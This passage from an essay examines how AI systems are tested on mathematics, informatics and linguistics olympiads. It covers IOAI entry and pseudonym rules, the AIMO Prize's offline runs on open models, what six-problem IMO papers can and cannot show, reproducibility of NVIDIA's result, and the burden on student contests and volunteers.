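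To win a medal, a company also had to submit a confidential record of both sessions, including the time of every input and output, each tool call, and the instructions that people had written. Jury members could check it for web searches or human corrections. The company produces the record itself and could in theory alter it, but the alterations would have to agree with the submission times on Kaggle. Only the assigned jury members see the record, so an honest company loses little by submitting it.

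IOAI let each organisation enter up to three models, of which at most one could be private, meaning unavailable to the public. Private models received a percentile rank for reference but no award, because the jury could not reproduce their results. This rule would have ruled out medals for the models that OpenAI and Google used in 2025. The page for entrants is less strict. It says only that a medal requires a verified score under the organisation's own name.

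Companies could not withdraw after a session, so they could not hide that a weak entry existed. But they could see their percentile scores and then choose within 48 hours whether to appear under their own name or a pseudonym. This weakens the protection, because a company with several entries could put its name to the best one and hide its connection to the others. If four models are equally good and one company has entered three of them, it has a three in four chance of having the top entry. Extra entries cost €25,000 each, which would not much deter a large laboratory.

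The organisers set aside three weeks after the contest for further submissions, then up to a week each for the committee, the jury and the board to review the results. They promised to publish the tasks within six weeks of the contest. After that, anyone can run a model on them and compare it with the official entries, but the tasks are no longer secret, so the model could have been trained on them.

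### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

A stricter approach is for the organisers to run the AI system themselves. In earlier rounds of the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, a series of Kaggle contests for open models, entrants uploaded programs that Kaggle ran on unpublished problems without an internet connection. The entrants never received the problems, so they could not train on them or help the model during the test. The organisers controlled the run, so they did not need to inspect records of it.

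This excludes models that developers will not hand over and systems that need hundreds of processors. NVIDIA's IMO entry, for example, would be far too large for a contest on one small machine. The prize therefore gives cleaner evidence about smaller open models than about the strongest systems.

In June 2026, the AIMO Prize (2026) announced a competition with six IMO-style problems and expert marking of proofs. It allowed only base models from three fully open families: OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus. Keeping the problems secret cannot rule out near-duplicates in a model's training data, but restricting the choice of models makes them easier to find. OLMo's training data is public, so researchers can search it after the contest. Entrants can train a permitted model further, so the search would also have to cover any data they added.

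### How much six problems can show

Even a perfectly run exam may be a weak test of what a model can do. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues this about the 35-point scores that OpenAI and Google reported that year. Epoch AI used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen (vEnhance), a coach of the US team. On his scale, a problem rated 5 is easy by IMO standards and one rated 50 is extremely hard.

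| 2025 problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 5 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 50 |

Both companies' models solved every problem rated 25 or below and failed the one rated 50. A model that can solve problems rated up to 25 and one that can solve problems rated up to 45 would both score 35 points on this paper. An IMO paper normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but the 2025 paper had only one hard problem. Forty-five contestants also tied on 35 points.

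Earlier systems had solved harder problems than the five the new models solved. Google's Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 on the 2025 USAMO, and AlphaProof, a Google system that writes computer-checkable proofs, had solved one rated 40 on the 2024 IMO. Epoch AI therefore concluded that the gold medals showed little new ability. But it credited the models with reliability, because each company submitted one proof per problem and all five were free of logical gaps.

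The ratings are one person's judgement of how hard the problems are for people. Epoch AI notes that no public model solved problem 1 in MathArena's tests, although it was the easiest for humans. Even so, the argument seems right about the limits of a single paper. It concerns difficulty rather than contamination, and a paper with a more even spread of difficulty would mostly answer it. By 2026 the limit was the maximum score of 42, which shows that a system can solve six particular problems, but not how much harder they could have been before it failed. The 2026 paper could still separate NVIDIA's system from Huawei's, but not the best systems from one another.

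Errors in the controls also have a larger effect on a small exam. One near-duplicate problem on an IMO paper can be worth 7 points, and NVIDIA cleared the gold threshold by one point. Official marking matters for the same reason. NVIDIA's own verifiers put its total at about 32, close to the official score, but an error of two points in the other direction would have changed the medal.

### Repeating the result

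A separate objection is that nobody outside the company can rerun an unreleased model to check whether its score was lucky or how much it depended on computing power. The IMO could confirm neither in 2025. A later release does not help if the company publishes a different model.

NVIDIA dealt with much of this by releasing the two specialised versions of its model, the code, the training data and the proofs it submitted. The third version was the standard model, which the paper describes as generally available. Repeating the competition run would take a laboratory with 100 comparable processors about two days. The 2026 problems are now public, so the 2027 paper would be the next clean IMO test of the released weights.

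Public leaderboards are better for repeated testing because they can run many models on several contests, with the same number of attempts and the same markers, and retest them later. But they can only test models that developers make available. In July 2025, the strongest public models scored at most 13 points on a paper on which two unreleased models scored 35, so anyone relying on a leaderboard alone would have badly underestimated the laboratories' best models. A controlled handover makes it possible to test such a model months before its release, when there is no public release date or stated training cutoff to compare with the exam date.

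### The cost to students and organisers

Organisers run olympiads for students, not to evaluate commercial products. The volunteer who wrote *IMO 2025* complained that reports on AI scores took attention away from contestants who had worked for years without the help of the internet or vast computing power. The post also calls for controlled tests with public rules and an arbiter from outside the AI companies. A mandatory delay seems easy for companies to accept, because they lose very little by waiting a week to announce a score.

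Sponsorship can give organisers a conflict of interest. In minutes from July 2025, a member of the IOI's international committee reported that some AI companies had been invited to compete on site. The idea had come up in sponsorship discussions, without the committee's involvement. Another member cited the backlash at the IMO as a warning. IOAI lets each sponsor enter two models free of charge, while other organisations get one, and every entrant can nominate a representative to the track's jury, subject to approval. IOAI's scientific committee and board still make the binding decisions about organisations, which limits the conflict but does not remove it.

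Marking takes volunteers' time as well. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) describes a workable arrangement from the International Linguistics Olympiad's own AI contest. Jury members volunteered to mark the AI systems' answers remotely in the week after the students' event, using the schemes they had written for the students. They did not know which model had written each paper. At least two people marked every problem, but they worked separately, without the in-person meetings they use to settle disagreements over contestants' papers.
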